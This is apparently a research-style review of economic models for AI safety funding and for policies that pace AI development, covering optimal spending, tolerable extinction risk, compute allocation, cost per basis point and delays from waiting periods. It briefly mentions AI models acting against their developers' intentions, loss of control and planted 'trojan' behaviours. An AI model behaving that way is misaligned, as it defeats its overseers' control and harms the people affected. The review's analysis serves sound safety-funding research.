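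Jones ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations to allow for uncertainty. Each run drew the initial risk uniformly from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, and ξ from 0 to 0.99. The value of a life and the number of years before the danger also varied. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Raising the maximum initial risk to 10% increased the average to 20.7%.

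These percentages come from a preliminary draft and appear to be too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and, according to the formula, reduces the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth only about 0.6 years of GDP, which is less than half of what this plan costs. The model seems to include the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

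If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 42 cents of benefit, so the best policy would be to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the best policy is again to spend about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Heavy spending is therefore still justified under those estimates, but not at Jones's cautious 1%.

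No study of past safety spending supports the range for ξ. The shape of the curve is also a guess, and it implies that the first billion dollars reduces risk only slightly more than the hundredth billion. If a few cheap measures would remove most of the risk, the ideal budget could be far smaller and still well worth spending.

### How much risk to tolerate

Someone deciding whether to build advanced AI at all needs to know how much risk its benefits could justify. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a safe world that grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI raises growth to as much as 40% but might cause extinction immediately. If W₀ is the total value of future consumption without this AI, and W₁ is its value with AI that turns out well, building it is worthwhile when:

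(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

The highest tolerable risk is therefore p = 1 − W₀/W₁. It depends mostly on risk aversion, θ, which controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With growth of 30% a year and future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the results are:

| Risk aversion, θ | Highest tolerable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so growth can raise welfare without limit, but when θ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which they consider realistic given studies of how individuals behave, although they warn that nobody knows whether attitudes to ordinary risks carry over to extinction.

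The steep drop in the table also depends on a less visible assumption about how far consumption exceeds the survival level. Welfare in the model is zero at the lowest consumption that keeps a person alive, and the published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. At American levels of consumption, this means a person could survive on a little over a dollar a year. With θ at 1.5, people are already 99.5% of the way to the welfare ceiling, so even unlimited growth could justify only a risk below 0.4%. If people consumed 50 times the survival level, the tolerable risk in the middle row would be about 9%, which is still lower than many estimates of the danger but about 30 times the published figure.

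Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, even with θ at 1, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world is investing far too little in alignment research. The estimate strongly supports spending money on safety if doing so reduces risk, but their model has no safety-returns curve, so it can't show how much risk a given amount of research would remove.

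### A hazard that depends on ability and knowledge

To show when safety work is most useful, modellers need a hazard rather than a one-off risk. A hazard is the chance of a catastrophe per month or year, given that none has happened yet. It changes with how capable AI is and how much people know about controlling it.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models one AI company over the 18 months between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The hazard is:

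Hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Gan applies the idea of state and step risks to AI itself. State risk builds up every month that a model is in use, because the model has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from training each more powerful model. Both grow as AI becomes more capable, and three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the second half of the progress. S is safety knowledge, which increases each month by:

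0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(safety share of compute / 5%)]

At the usual 5% share, safety knowledge halves the hazard about every eight months. Quadrupling the share speeds up learning by only 50%, because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, such as lessons from studying models already in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns. Adding up the monthly hazards gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

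The figure of 0.086 comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project. In its worked example, the chance of losing control of AI is 75% at full speed and 40% if companies must show that their systems are safe before continuing. Gan models the second case as an initial 12-month pause during which safety research continues. Twelve months of learning multiply the later hazard by 0.36, which reduces H from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to the 40% chance. The model therefore reproduces one group's opinion about a somewhat different policy. Gan acknowledges that matching this target does not validate the assumed returns to safety research.

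A year of delay removes 35 percentage points of risk in this calculation, compared with one point in McAleese's. Both could be right, since McAleese had in mind a year of research by people in 2022, while Gan's pause happens after AI has automated software engineering. But nobody has tested whether automation would make safety research that much more productive. A funder's choice between the two figures largely determines whether they will find delay worthwhile.

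Gan then looks for the division of compute that reduces risk most without taking too much from customers. The main case limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the company moves a fixed share of its compute from customers to safety, the safety share can rise to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 58%. If it concentrates the safety work early, the probability falls to 51%. The early plan starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5% about halfway through the progress. Safety knowledge gained early protects people for the rest of the period, and moving compute early takes less from customers because the company has less compute at that stage.

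If full speed instead carries a 25% risk, the same approach reduces it to 14%. Gan assumes that a pause would reduce the hazard by the same proportion in both cases, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. H falls by about 49% in each case.

Both results also assume that the danger ends once AI reaches the final milestone, for instance because AI that people still control can help align its successors. Gan tested a fixed plan with the same limit on lost services in a world where the danger continues, and the probability of catastrophe was over 99%. Whether the danger ends matters far more to a funder than how the company divides its compute during those 18 months.

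*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two competing firms, instead makes the hazard depend on how far the most capable AI exceeds a safety threshold. The threshold rises over time as safety improves, and there is no danger below it. A long enough pause would therefore eliminate the risk, whereas in Gan's model knowledge reduces the risk by a percentage and never to zero. The threshold model strongly supports waiting until safety catches up, while Gan's model favours continuing to improve safety for as long as this takes little time or effort. No data exist to choose between them.

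### Taking compute from customers or from research

Extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the final milestone by about three days. This delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI becomes very dangerous, but it also exposes people to each level of AI ability for longer. In the main case, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so a point taken from capability research reduces the hazard by 25% more than a point taken from serving customers.

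It also costs customers more than one might expect. They get better models later, and they have to wait longer for the compute that the company will no longer need for capability research once it reaches the final milestone. Gan's condition compares the two sources by what each achieves for the services lost. Capability research is the cheaper source when:

(hazard removed ÷ services lost, taking from research) > (hazard removed ÷ services lost, taking from customers)

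Under the fixed plan with 14.8% for safety, whether it is better to take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research depends on the share of compute that customers could use after the final milestone. The two sources are equally good at a share of 63.5%. If customers could use 95%, they would lose a lot of services if the project finished late. Taking slightly more compute from customers would then remove 0.084 units of hazard per unit of lost services, compared with 0.062 for capability research. If customers could use only 45%, capability research would be the better source, removing 0.111 units of hazard per unit of lost services.

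The break-even share is the same whether the risk at full speed is 75% or 25%, so people who disagree about the overall danger could still agree on who should give up compute. But the share would fall to 38% if safety research were a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, and customers would then be the cheaper source of compute in both cases. At that productivity, slowing capability research would mainly prolong the exposure to danger.

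The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how the company already divides its compute. If capability research uses more than 64%, the company gives up less by taking compute from research than from customers, however much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from slowing capability research. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

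### When companies compete

The company in Gan's model does what a regulator tells it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models companies that choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, while putting them into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe if it succeeds. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, each company puts a larger share into speed, which makes catastrophe more likely.

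A company may keep racing even when it expects the result to do it more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), this is because a catastrophe caused by a competitor would hurt the company just as badly, so it gains little safety by dropping out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that both firms could still race at full speed even if safety improves almost as fast as companies can develop AI.

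Giving every company more resources can therefore make AI safer when few are competing, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but it makes catastrophe more likely when too many are competing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive this from the companies' incentives and do not measure how much safety a dollar buys, so they establish the direction of the effect but not its size. Funders still have reason to ask whether a company that receives a grant would spend its own safety budget on speed instead.

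## Estimating risk reduction per dollar

Jones asked how much a whole society should spend on AI safety. A funder with a fixed budget has a narrower problem, which is to decide which grants to make. Funders' spreadsheets and simulation tools work it out as a chain of estimates. Money pays for people or outputs, these solve some share of a problem, solving it lowers the risk of catastrophe, and the lower risk has some value in lives or years of life:

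Risk reduced = work bought × share of the problem solved per unit of work × risk that comes from the problem

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 million grant pays five researchers for a year, that each does 0.01% of the work needed to solve a problem, and that the problem adds 10 percentage points to existential risk. The grant then reduces risk by 5 × 0.0001 × 10 = 0.005 percentage points. Funders usually count in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this is half a basis point, at $2 million per basis point. With eight billion people alive, the grant saves 400,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $2.50.

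Good global health charities save a life for about $5,000, so the grant looks 2,000 times as cost-effective. But while the funder can look up salaries, the 0.01% is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The tools differ mainly in how many steps of the estimate they cover before the guesses become too uncertain.

### Rethink Priorities' model

The Rethink Priorities model extends the estimate to the value of the lives saved. For a project on existential risk, the user enters its cost, the chance that it has no effect, the chance that its effect, if any, is good, and the size of the effect. In the model, the project changes the risk for a few decades at most. The user also sets the yearly risk of extinction in several future eras and the last year to count. If that year is far enough away, the user also sets how fast people spread to other stars and how many live around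 each one.

The default settings include an "AI misalignment megaproject" that costs many billions of dollars and has a 97.3% chance of doing nothing. If it has an effect, it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of backfiring. Even a successful project makes no difference in most simulations, because humanity either would have survived without it or dies out anyway.

One user recorded these results from the default settings:

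| Project | Years of healthy life per $1,000 | Simulations in which it made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor people | 1.7 | 100% |
| Nanotechnology safety megaproject | 73 | Under 0.1% |
| Portfolio of projects on biological risk | 132 | Under 0.1% |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 | Under 0.4% |
| Campaigns for chicken welfare | 719 | 81% |

On average, the AI project does about 90 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, but it almost always achieves nothing. When the user gave extra weight to bad outcomes or to wasted money, the project's score fell as low as −56.

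A commenter thought that $8 billion should buy much more than a 3% chance of success. Rethink Priorities replied that alignment might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or easy enough that the money isn't needed, and that even a working solution might not be adopted. These are reasonable grounds for a low number, but not for 3% in particular. The team had hoped to offer authoritative defaults but could not agree on them, and now tells users to put very little trust in the defaults it provides.

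Rare successes also make the average hard to calculate. If a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, a batch of 150,000 simulations will contain 1.5 successes on average, and 22% of batches will contain none. When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, the average swung between positive and negative from one batch to the next and stabilized only after billions of simulations. One commenter suggested the better method of calculating the chance of preventing extinction and the value of preventing it separately, then multiplying them. This avoids running simulations in which the project does nothing.

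### How long the future lasts

By default, the model covers the years up to 3023 and limits the population to what the Earth can support. One commenter thought a thousand years was far too short for people who care about the distant future and several times too long for those who don't. Another complained that the model undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰, because surviving the next few dangerous decades could lead to the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy lives.

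Rethink Priorities agreed that the model underestimates the value of a very long future, and described the thousand-year limit as a compromise. Users can extend the limit, but then the time until extinction and the speed of expansion into space matter most. The team argued that raising the population further would be pointless, since existential risk projects would already have the highest average value and users would still have to decide how to treat the tiny chance of success. Extending the limit also makes the comparison less fair, because the model includes the long-term effects of preventing extinction but not those of cash transfers or animal welfare campaigns.

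The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest risk estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, objects to the arithmetic behind such enormous values. His *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* identifies three common errors: treating a reduction in risk over a short period as a reduction for all of the future, ignoring the other dangers that survivors would still face, and assuming that the population will grow to fill whatever space is available. Murphy (2024) brings these criticisms together.

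To illustrate the second error, suppose a project lowers this century's risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. If the risk in every later century is *q*, humanity lasts 1/*q* more centuries on average after surviving this one, so the project adds 0.01/*q* centuries of survival.

| Risk in each later century | Survival added, no time limit | Survival added, next ten centuries only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 6.5 years |
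| 1% | 100 years | 9.6 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 10 years |

Without a time limit, the project's value varies a thousandfold depending on a number that nobody can measure. A limit like Rethink Priorities' default removes almost all of this variation, so the choice of limit settles most of the dispute before the user enters anything about AI.

Thorstad's argument also undermines the idea that a more dangerous world makes safety work more valuable. If the risk is 10% in every century, eliminating it for this century adds 0.10 × 10 = 1 century of survival. If the risk is 1% in every century, eliminating it for this century adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 century, the same amount. People who think the current risk is high can claim an astronomical value for safety work only if they expect the risk to be low afterwards.

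Many of them believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and will be much safer once it has, for instance, an aligned superintelligence. Even a small chance of this can greatly raise a project's value. If there is a 1% chance that the later risk is 0.01% a century and a 99% chance that it is 10%, the project in the table adds about 110 years on average, 11 times what it adds if the risk is certain to stay at 10%. One commenter on the Rethink Priorities model rejected Thorstad's paper for this reason, saying it implies an astronomically low probability that a civilisation will spread between the stars and become very hard to destroy.

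Another commenter answered that people tend to notice the astronomical reward but not how improbable it might be. At today's population, 10⁷⁰ lives would require a risk of about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. A much larger population would need less time, but the probability of such futures could still fall faster than their value rises. The answer would then depend on the choice of probability distribution, which would have almost no evidence behind it. The time of perils is a good reason not to assume that the risk stays constant, but it doesn't justify using 10⁷⁰ lives in a calculation.

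If two AI safety grants reduce the same risk over the same period, a funder can choose between them without estimating the value of the future, because that value multiplies both results equally and can't change their order. The funder only has to compare what each grant costs per basis point of risk reduction.

### What a basis point should cost

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) reviews ten ways of judging grants meant to reduce existential risk and proposes three thresholds. Randomised trials are impossible because nobody can run several copies of the world and compare how often catastrophe occurs. Scoring projects on a checklist is easy but misleading, because a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as good. Sempere recommends estimating intermediate outputs and using thresholds to catch the clearest cases, with direct estimates of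 risk as a possible addition.

Earlier suggestions for the most a funder should pay per basis point ranged from $100 million to over $70 billion. Sempere thinks many of them answered the wrong question. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves, in expectation, 800,000 of the people now alive, so at $5,000 a life it is worth $4 billion. This is a sensible limit for someone choosing between AI safety and global health. But someone who has already decided to spend the money on existential risk should not pay $4 billion for a reduction available elsewhere for $10 million.

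| Decision | Basis of the threshold | Median price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Fund enthusiastically if cheaper | $3–15 billion of available funding has to remove a total risk of 7–30% | $4.2 million |
| Fund if cheaper | The cost of the AI safety community divided by the risk it has removed | $27 million |
| Reject if dearer | 10–100 million people work for 5–50 years to remove a risk of 100% | $3.2 billion |

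The first threshold, the price a funder should eagerly pay for a basis point of risk reduction, oddly halves if the total risk doubles, because the same budget has to cover twice as many basis points. The third threshold should rule out very few projects, since it is the price if all of humanity made a huge and inefficient effort.

The second threshold is the most useful and the least certain. Sempere assumes that AI safety work has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, and that it took 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. These assumptions give a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction. SoGive added that the risk reduction could be larger and the community smaller than Sempere assumes.

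The average cost in the same simulation is about $94 billion per basis point, thousands of times the median, because the community achieves almost nothing in a few runs and the cost per basis point in those runs is enormous. A tool that reports only average cost per unit of benefit can therefore make a cost-effective intervention look far too expensive. Averaging the basis points bought per $1 million avoids this problem. That average is 0.136, equivalent to $7.4 million per basis point, and is the right measure for a funder with a fixed sum who wants to reduce risk as much as possible on average.

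Small errors in these conversions can also reverse a decision. Sempere cites an estimate that Rethink Priorities' default megaproject reduces existential risk by 0.6% for $8–20 billion, and converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point, which would beat even the most demanding threshold. But if the 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points, the cost is $133–333 million per basis point, which is worse than the median for existing safety work.

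The real cost could be even higher. The megaproject made a difference in under 0.4% of simulations, so it can't have prevented a catastrophe in 0.6% of them. The 0.6% figure came from a forum comment and may describe only the cases in which the project succeeds, or an earlier version of the settings.

### Counting research years instead of risk

The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building non-profit, commissioned models that stop much earlier in the chain. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a full year's work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Other work counts for more or less:

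Research years = time × type of researcher × ability × relevance × productivity × discount for delay × chance of staying in AI

The model adds this up over each participant's career, with and without the programme, and takes the difference. It counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist.

In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then work for 58 years on a relevant topic instead of an irrelevant one. This gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 expected research years per student and 11.6 in total, or 58 per $1 million.

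The calculation for a real programme, which gave undergraduates $50,000 in research stipends, starts from the same assumptions. At 1.16 research years per student, the programme produces 28 research years. Better estimates of the students' career prospects raise the total to 130, because a few of them might become professors. Adjusting for the students' ability and the relevance of their topics raises it to 900. Adjusting for productivity, people leaving the field and delay then reduces it to 17.

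Delay matters so much because the model values research 20% less for each year before it happens. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth of one done today. The justification is that early work on a neglected topic can shape a whole field. People who think useful safety research needs more advanced AI systems could reasonably value later research more instead.

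The table combines results for the student programmes with those from a companion model for professionals. "Trojans" are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in an AI system.

| Programme | Cost | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Social event at an AI conference | $5,200 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at an AI conference | $110,000 | 3,300 |
| Contest to detect trojans | $65,000 | 390 |
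| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 340 |
| Funding a top scientist for one year | $500,000 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 140 |
| Funding a top PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9 million | 4.7 |

The social's huge lead comes from its tiny budget and the bold assumption that it moved every attendee slightly towards more relevant research topics. In the model, this shift is worth 150 research years, or about half a year per attendee. Nobody could spend $1 million on such events at the same rate of return. The Atlas Fellowship's low score also deserves caution, since its main organisers were too busy to check the inputs and the model leaves out its aims outside safety research.

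An organisation that stops its estimate at research years can check it within a few years by counting its participants and following their careers, and can then correct the model. It will probably never observe how much it changed the risk of extinction. It can also compare research programmes without deciding how much risk a research year removes. If 10,000 research years remove one basis point of risk, the stipends cost $29 million per basis point and the top scientist costs $59 million. If it takes 20,000 research years, both costs double, and the stipends still remove about twice as much risk per dollar.

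But the funder needs the missing number to compare research with anything else. A campaign for a new law that costs $40 million per basis point would reduce risk less per dollar than the stipends at the first rate, and more at the second. Measured in research years, the campaign would score zero, because that unit doesn't count the work of politicians or lobbyists.

The unit also includes hidden judgements about risk. In the model, a year spent on trojans counts as much as ten years on adversarial robustness, which only makes sense as a belief about which topic does more to make AI safer. Plausible changes to the models' assumptions about relevance could change a programme's impact a thousandfold, while changing labour costs or job prospects made little difference to the student results.

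### Minutes of video per dollar

Videos are even easier to measure than careers. Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to start a public evaluator for AI safety modelled on GiveWell, which rates global health charities. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

Views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience factor is 1 for a random member of the public and higher for influential people. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, an early maker of AI safety videos. Alignment ranges from 1, for exactly the message the funder wants, to −1, for its opposite. For example, if 100,000 people watch a third of a 12-minute video, the total viewing time is 400,000 minutes. Multiplying by an audience factor of 5, a fidelity of 0.5 and an alignment of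 0.8 gives 800,000 adjusted minutes, or 200 per dollar if the video cost $4,000.

Chen and Abramovitch found that good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Advertising on YouTube buys about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement buys about 24 after a generous adjustment for its audience. The advertising figures exclude production costs, so the comparisons understate the channels' advantage if the quality factors are right.

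Even the measurable inputs were unreliable. One creator, who had an interest in the result, replied that the analysis had understated the viewing time of his short videos tenfold and counted $24,000 of funding when he had used $8,000. By his calculation, the correct score was 389 instead of 18. He also pointed out that the figures for one podcast included about 16 million views of other videos. A public spreadsheet makes mistakes like these much easier to find.

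His follow-up, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if funders want people to act. A video by a little-known channel, Siliconversations, asked viewers to email their political representatives about AI and led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A more polished video with about 18 times as many views apparently led to far fewer emails. Siliconversations had been missing from the list of channels, but ranking by emails would put it near the top.

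But an email may not lead to a law, and a video that starts someone on a slow career change might produce no emails. The creator suggests dividing the path from first hearing of AI risk to working on it into stages, and comparing only videos that serve the same stage. This would give up the single ranking that Chen and Abramovitch wanted, but the remaining comparisons would be more believable.

### What to check in an estimate

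Whatever the unit, the estimate should count only what would not have happened otherwise. Arb Research assessed AI Safety Camp, a training programme, partly by surveying former participants about whether it had turned them towards safety research. Some who had entered the field believed they were already heading there. Arb Research estimated that the camp had likely led 5–10% of participants into safety research, with 7.9% as its most reasonable single figure. If the camp had this effect on none of those who didn't respond to the survey, the share would be 1.6%. A hypothetical programme that trains 100 people for $300,000 would spend about $38,000 per additional researcher at the 7.9% rate and $188,000 at the 1.6% rate.

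Several organisations can each pass this test and still claim the same success. If a project that removes one basis point of risk needs both a funder and a mentor, each can truthfully say the reduction would not have happened without them, and their reports will add up to two basis points. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit by averaging what each party adds over every order in which they could have joined, which here gives each half a basis point. Sempere considers exact Shapley values impossible to calculate for existential risk, but suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people needed for the success.

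Many estimates also divide a field's total achievement by its size. This gives the average return, but a funder needs the return on the next dollar. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* noted that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of 1,000 to avert a disaster, and proposed assuming that each doubling of effort reduces risk by a fixed amount. Suppose a field has grown from 10 people to 1,000, each doubling removed 0.3 percentage points of risk, and each person costs $500,000 over a career. The average cost is about $2.5 million per basis point of risk removed, but the next researcher removes risk at a cost of about $11.5 million per basis point. Sempere's benchmark and the video rankings both use averages, so a new grant could achieve considerably less per dollar than either implies.

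The last thing to look for is whether the estimate can be negative, as Rethink Priorities' can. In its default megaproject, a backfire does 30% as much harm as a success does good, so allowing for harm lowers the expected benefit by only 13%. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the reduction would be 43%, and if it were more than 2.3 times as large, the project would do more harm than good on average. Sempere worries that the AI safety community may have drawn attention to the power of AI and helped start the companies now racing to build it, but the benchmark counts only the community's positive effects. If any of that harm was real, the benchmark's figure of $27 million per basis point is too low.

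## Comparing policies that slow AI development

Funders' tools rarely cover laws, but a takeoff model can estimate how long a law would delay advanced AI. Demand for such estimates arose suddenly in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability.

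*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he wants companies to slow down enough to manage the risks.

The AI Futures Project used its takeoff model to estimate the effects of several of these policies, and its online policy explorer shows example trajectories. Because the estimates come from one group, the differences between them are mostly due to the policies. If one group had estimated the effects of a cap and another the effects of a waiting period, the differences would also be due to their disagreements about timelines.

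### The policies

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that it can use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean count all work that does this towards the cap, including experiments, preparing data, training, and running the AI systems that help with these tasks. In their illustration, an unrestricted company uses 66% of its compute this way and 19% to serve customers. Under a 20% cap, the share used to serve customers would rise to 51%.

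Under a waiting period, a company may finish a new model but may not use it to improve later models until a set time has passed, though research can continue with older models. Amodei's version, which Lifland quotes, would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities and last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

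In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the forum user annawang (2026) details one such rule. The waiting period begins when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and until it ends the company can use the model only for safety testing. The wait would initially last 10 days and could rise to 90, since some faults of more capable models take longer to find.

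A freeze bars any model, old or new, from doing AI research if its ability is above a set level. A training delay postpones a training run while research continues. Anthropic delayed its next model this way, moving the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January.

### The estimated delays

| Policy | When it applies | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
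| 15% cap on compute for capabilities | From January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |
| 60–90 day wait | From January 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | From January 2027 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | Throughout takeoff | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Throughout takeoff | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
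| Six-week pretraining delay | Once, until January 2027 | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

The estimate for the cap comes from Larsen and Dean, who call it rough. The others are medians from Lifland, who stresses that the distributions for the 60–90 day wait are wide. The estimates also use different milestones. Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes after the Superhuman AI Researcher, and "intelligence explosion" and "dangerous capabilities" are looser terms. A difference of a few weeks between two rows with different milestones therefore means little, but the gap between a year and three days is far too large to be explained by the choice of milestone.

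Lifland calls one assumption behind the 60–90 day estimates generous. In his simulation, every small improvement to a model has to wait, but Amodei's rule covers only significantly more capable models. A company following the rule could use minor updates immediately, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

### Why a wait can cause a delay longer than itself

If a company has to wait before using each new model it develops, the delays accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model takes 12 units of research. The company starts at 2 units a month, and its research speed doubles each time its researchers can use a new model. The table compares a company that uses every model immediately with one that has to wait two months each time.

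| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| 2 | Month 9 | Month 10 | 1 month |
| 3 | Month 10.5 | Month 12.5 | 2 months |
| 4 | Month 11.3 | Month 14 | 2.8 months |
| 5 | Month 11.6 | Month 15 | 3.4 months |

Both companies finish model 1 in month 6. The company with the wait then works at the old speed for two months and completes 4 of the 12 units for model 2. It uses model 1 for the remaining 8 units, which take another two months. Model 2 is therefore a month late, and the company also has to wait two months before using it for later research. By model 5, the delay is 3.4 months.

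If research stopped completely during each wait, model 5 would be eight months late. The delay is less than half that because researchers still have the previous model. Gould and Bostock say Amodei's proposal has a modest effect for the same reason, because companies would carry on with the best model they had already deployed, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

Gould and Bostock used the same takeoff model as Lifland and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland's figures for the same two policies are a little lower or about the same, because he stopped at earlier milestones. The delay grows at later milestones, as in the table above. For the 14-day wait, it is about two weeks at the Superhuman AI Researcher, four weeks at Top-Expert-Dominating AI and just over five at superintelligence. The agreement suggests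 the arithmetic is right, but it can't confirm the model, because both sets of estimates depend on it.

A longer wait causes more delay in total but less for each day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 times its own length and the 60-day wait by 2.1 times. Similarly, in the invented example, a half-month wait delays model 5 by 2 times its own length and the two-month wait by 1.7 times. Progress is slower during a long wait, so the model that researchers can't use yet is less far ahead of the old one than it would otherwise be.

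A wait also limits how quickly AI can improve itself when each model helps to build the next. With a 60-day wait, this can happen only about six times a year. The limit matters little if companies would otherwise release a much better model twice a year, but a great deal if they could release one every week. The AI Futures Project considers this a major advantage, because the wait has the most effect where takeoff is fastest and therefore most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself also have less reason to oppose the rule, since they should expect it to have little effect. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The median delay probably understates the wait's value in limiting rapid self-improvement.

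A freeze acts on the same feedback but has no fixed end. If the company in the example could never use anything better than model 1 for research, every later model would take three months. Model 5 would be finished in month 18, more than six months late, and each further model would add almost three months to the delay. The effect depends on how capable AI is when the freeze begins, so it can't be given as a single number. The AI Futures Project thinks a country acting alone could manage a freeze only at a fairly high level of ability.

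### Why a delayed training run matters less

A training delay postpones one model, once. In the example, suppose the company gets model 2 six weeks late but has no waiting period. Research continues with model 1 at half the speed, so by the time model 2 is ready, researchers have already done half the work for model 3. Model 3 and its successors are about three weeks late. More generally:

Delay = length of the hold-up × (1 − research speed without the model / research speed with it)

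Real models rarely double the speed of research. If the new model would make research 6% faster, holding it up for six weeks delays progress by about 2.4 days, in line with Lifland's estimate of two to three days. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated than this formula, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the delay. One possible reason is that a company can't get the full benefit of a better training method until it has used that method to train a model.

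Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying training without slowing research can also create a "software overhang", in which researchers keep finding better methods that no model uses yet. When training resumes, models' abilities could jump suddenly. In the meantime, other countries might steal the unused methods or learn of them in other ways. For a similar reason, annawang's version of the waiting period lets companies continue training a model during its wait.

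Amodei considers the delay much more important than Lifland's estimate suggests. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over a rival company, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

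Lifland replies that the six-week postponement delays dangerous abilities less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff. Amodei is describing what the company gives up, while Lifland is estimating how much extra time everyone gets before AI becomes dangerous. The commercial loss could be serious if Anthropic's next product reaches customers six weeks late. But if research loses only two or three days, Anthropic's research lead shrinks by about the same amount, so comparing six weeks with that lead exaggerates both the sacrifice and the benefit.

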